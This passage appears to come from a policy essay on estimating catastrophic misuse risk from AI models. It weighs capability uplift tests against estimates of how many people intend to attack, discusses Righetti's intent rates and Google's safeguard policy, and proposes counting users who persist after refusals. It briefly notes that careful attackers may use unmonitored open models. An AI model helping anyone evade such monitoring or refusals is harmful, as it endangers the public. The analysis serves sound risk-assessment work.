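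Secrecy makes a company's conclusions hard to check, and a company has an interest in finding that its product is safe. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with redactions and aims to have independent outsiders review them. Reviewers of an ideation test would need to see enough of the raw answers to judge the scoring, even if the public saw only the result.

### If few people want to attack

Capability tests measure what people could do with AI, so they can estimate changes in s and, with the designs above, parts of q and r, but not N, the number of willing people. A sound test that finds no uplift is reassuring however many people want to attack, at least for that model and that task. A large uplift is harder to interpret, because tripling the chance of success matters a great deal if 1,000 people would try and not at all if nobody would.

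To estimate risk from capability, Righetti had to add his own estimates of intent. He assumes that 0.03 in a million science and engineering graduates would try to make a virus in a given year, and 0.01 in a million people in a much larger group with less relevant training. He doubles both rates when AI coaching is available. On his central figures, that doubling accounts for about two-fifths of the final risk, and no test of a model's scientific ability could confirm it. If all his rates were ten times too high, his risk estimate would be too, however accurate the laboratory trials were.

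Google considers intent after the capability test. When it judges whether its safeguards are adequate, it may consider how often people have attempted misuse and how severe the results were, and it may accept weaker safeguards where attempts are unlikely. This is sensible for attacks that people already know how to carry out, but risky for weapons that used to look impossible, because people who gave up on them left no record.

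AI companies have some evidence that terrorism researchers lack. They could use their records to count how many users ask for help with mass violence, how many return after a refusal and how many move from general questions to practical steps. Many of these users are probably curious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot, and a careful attacker may use an open model that no company monitors, so the records would be a poor measure of how many people are willing to attack. But a rise in persistent requests after the release of a more capable model would be a warning that easier attacks were attracting more people. Forecasters could also help by estimating separately, in future surveys, how many people would attempt an attack and how many of those would succeed.
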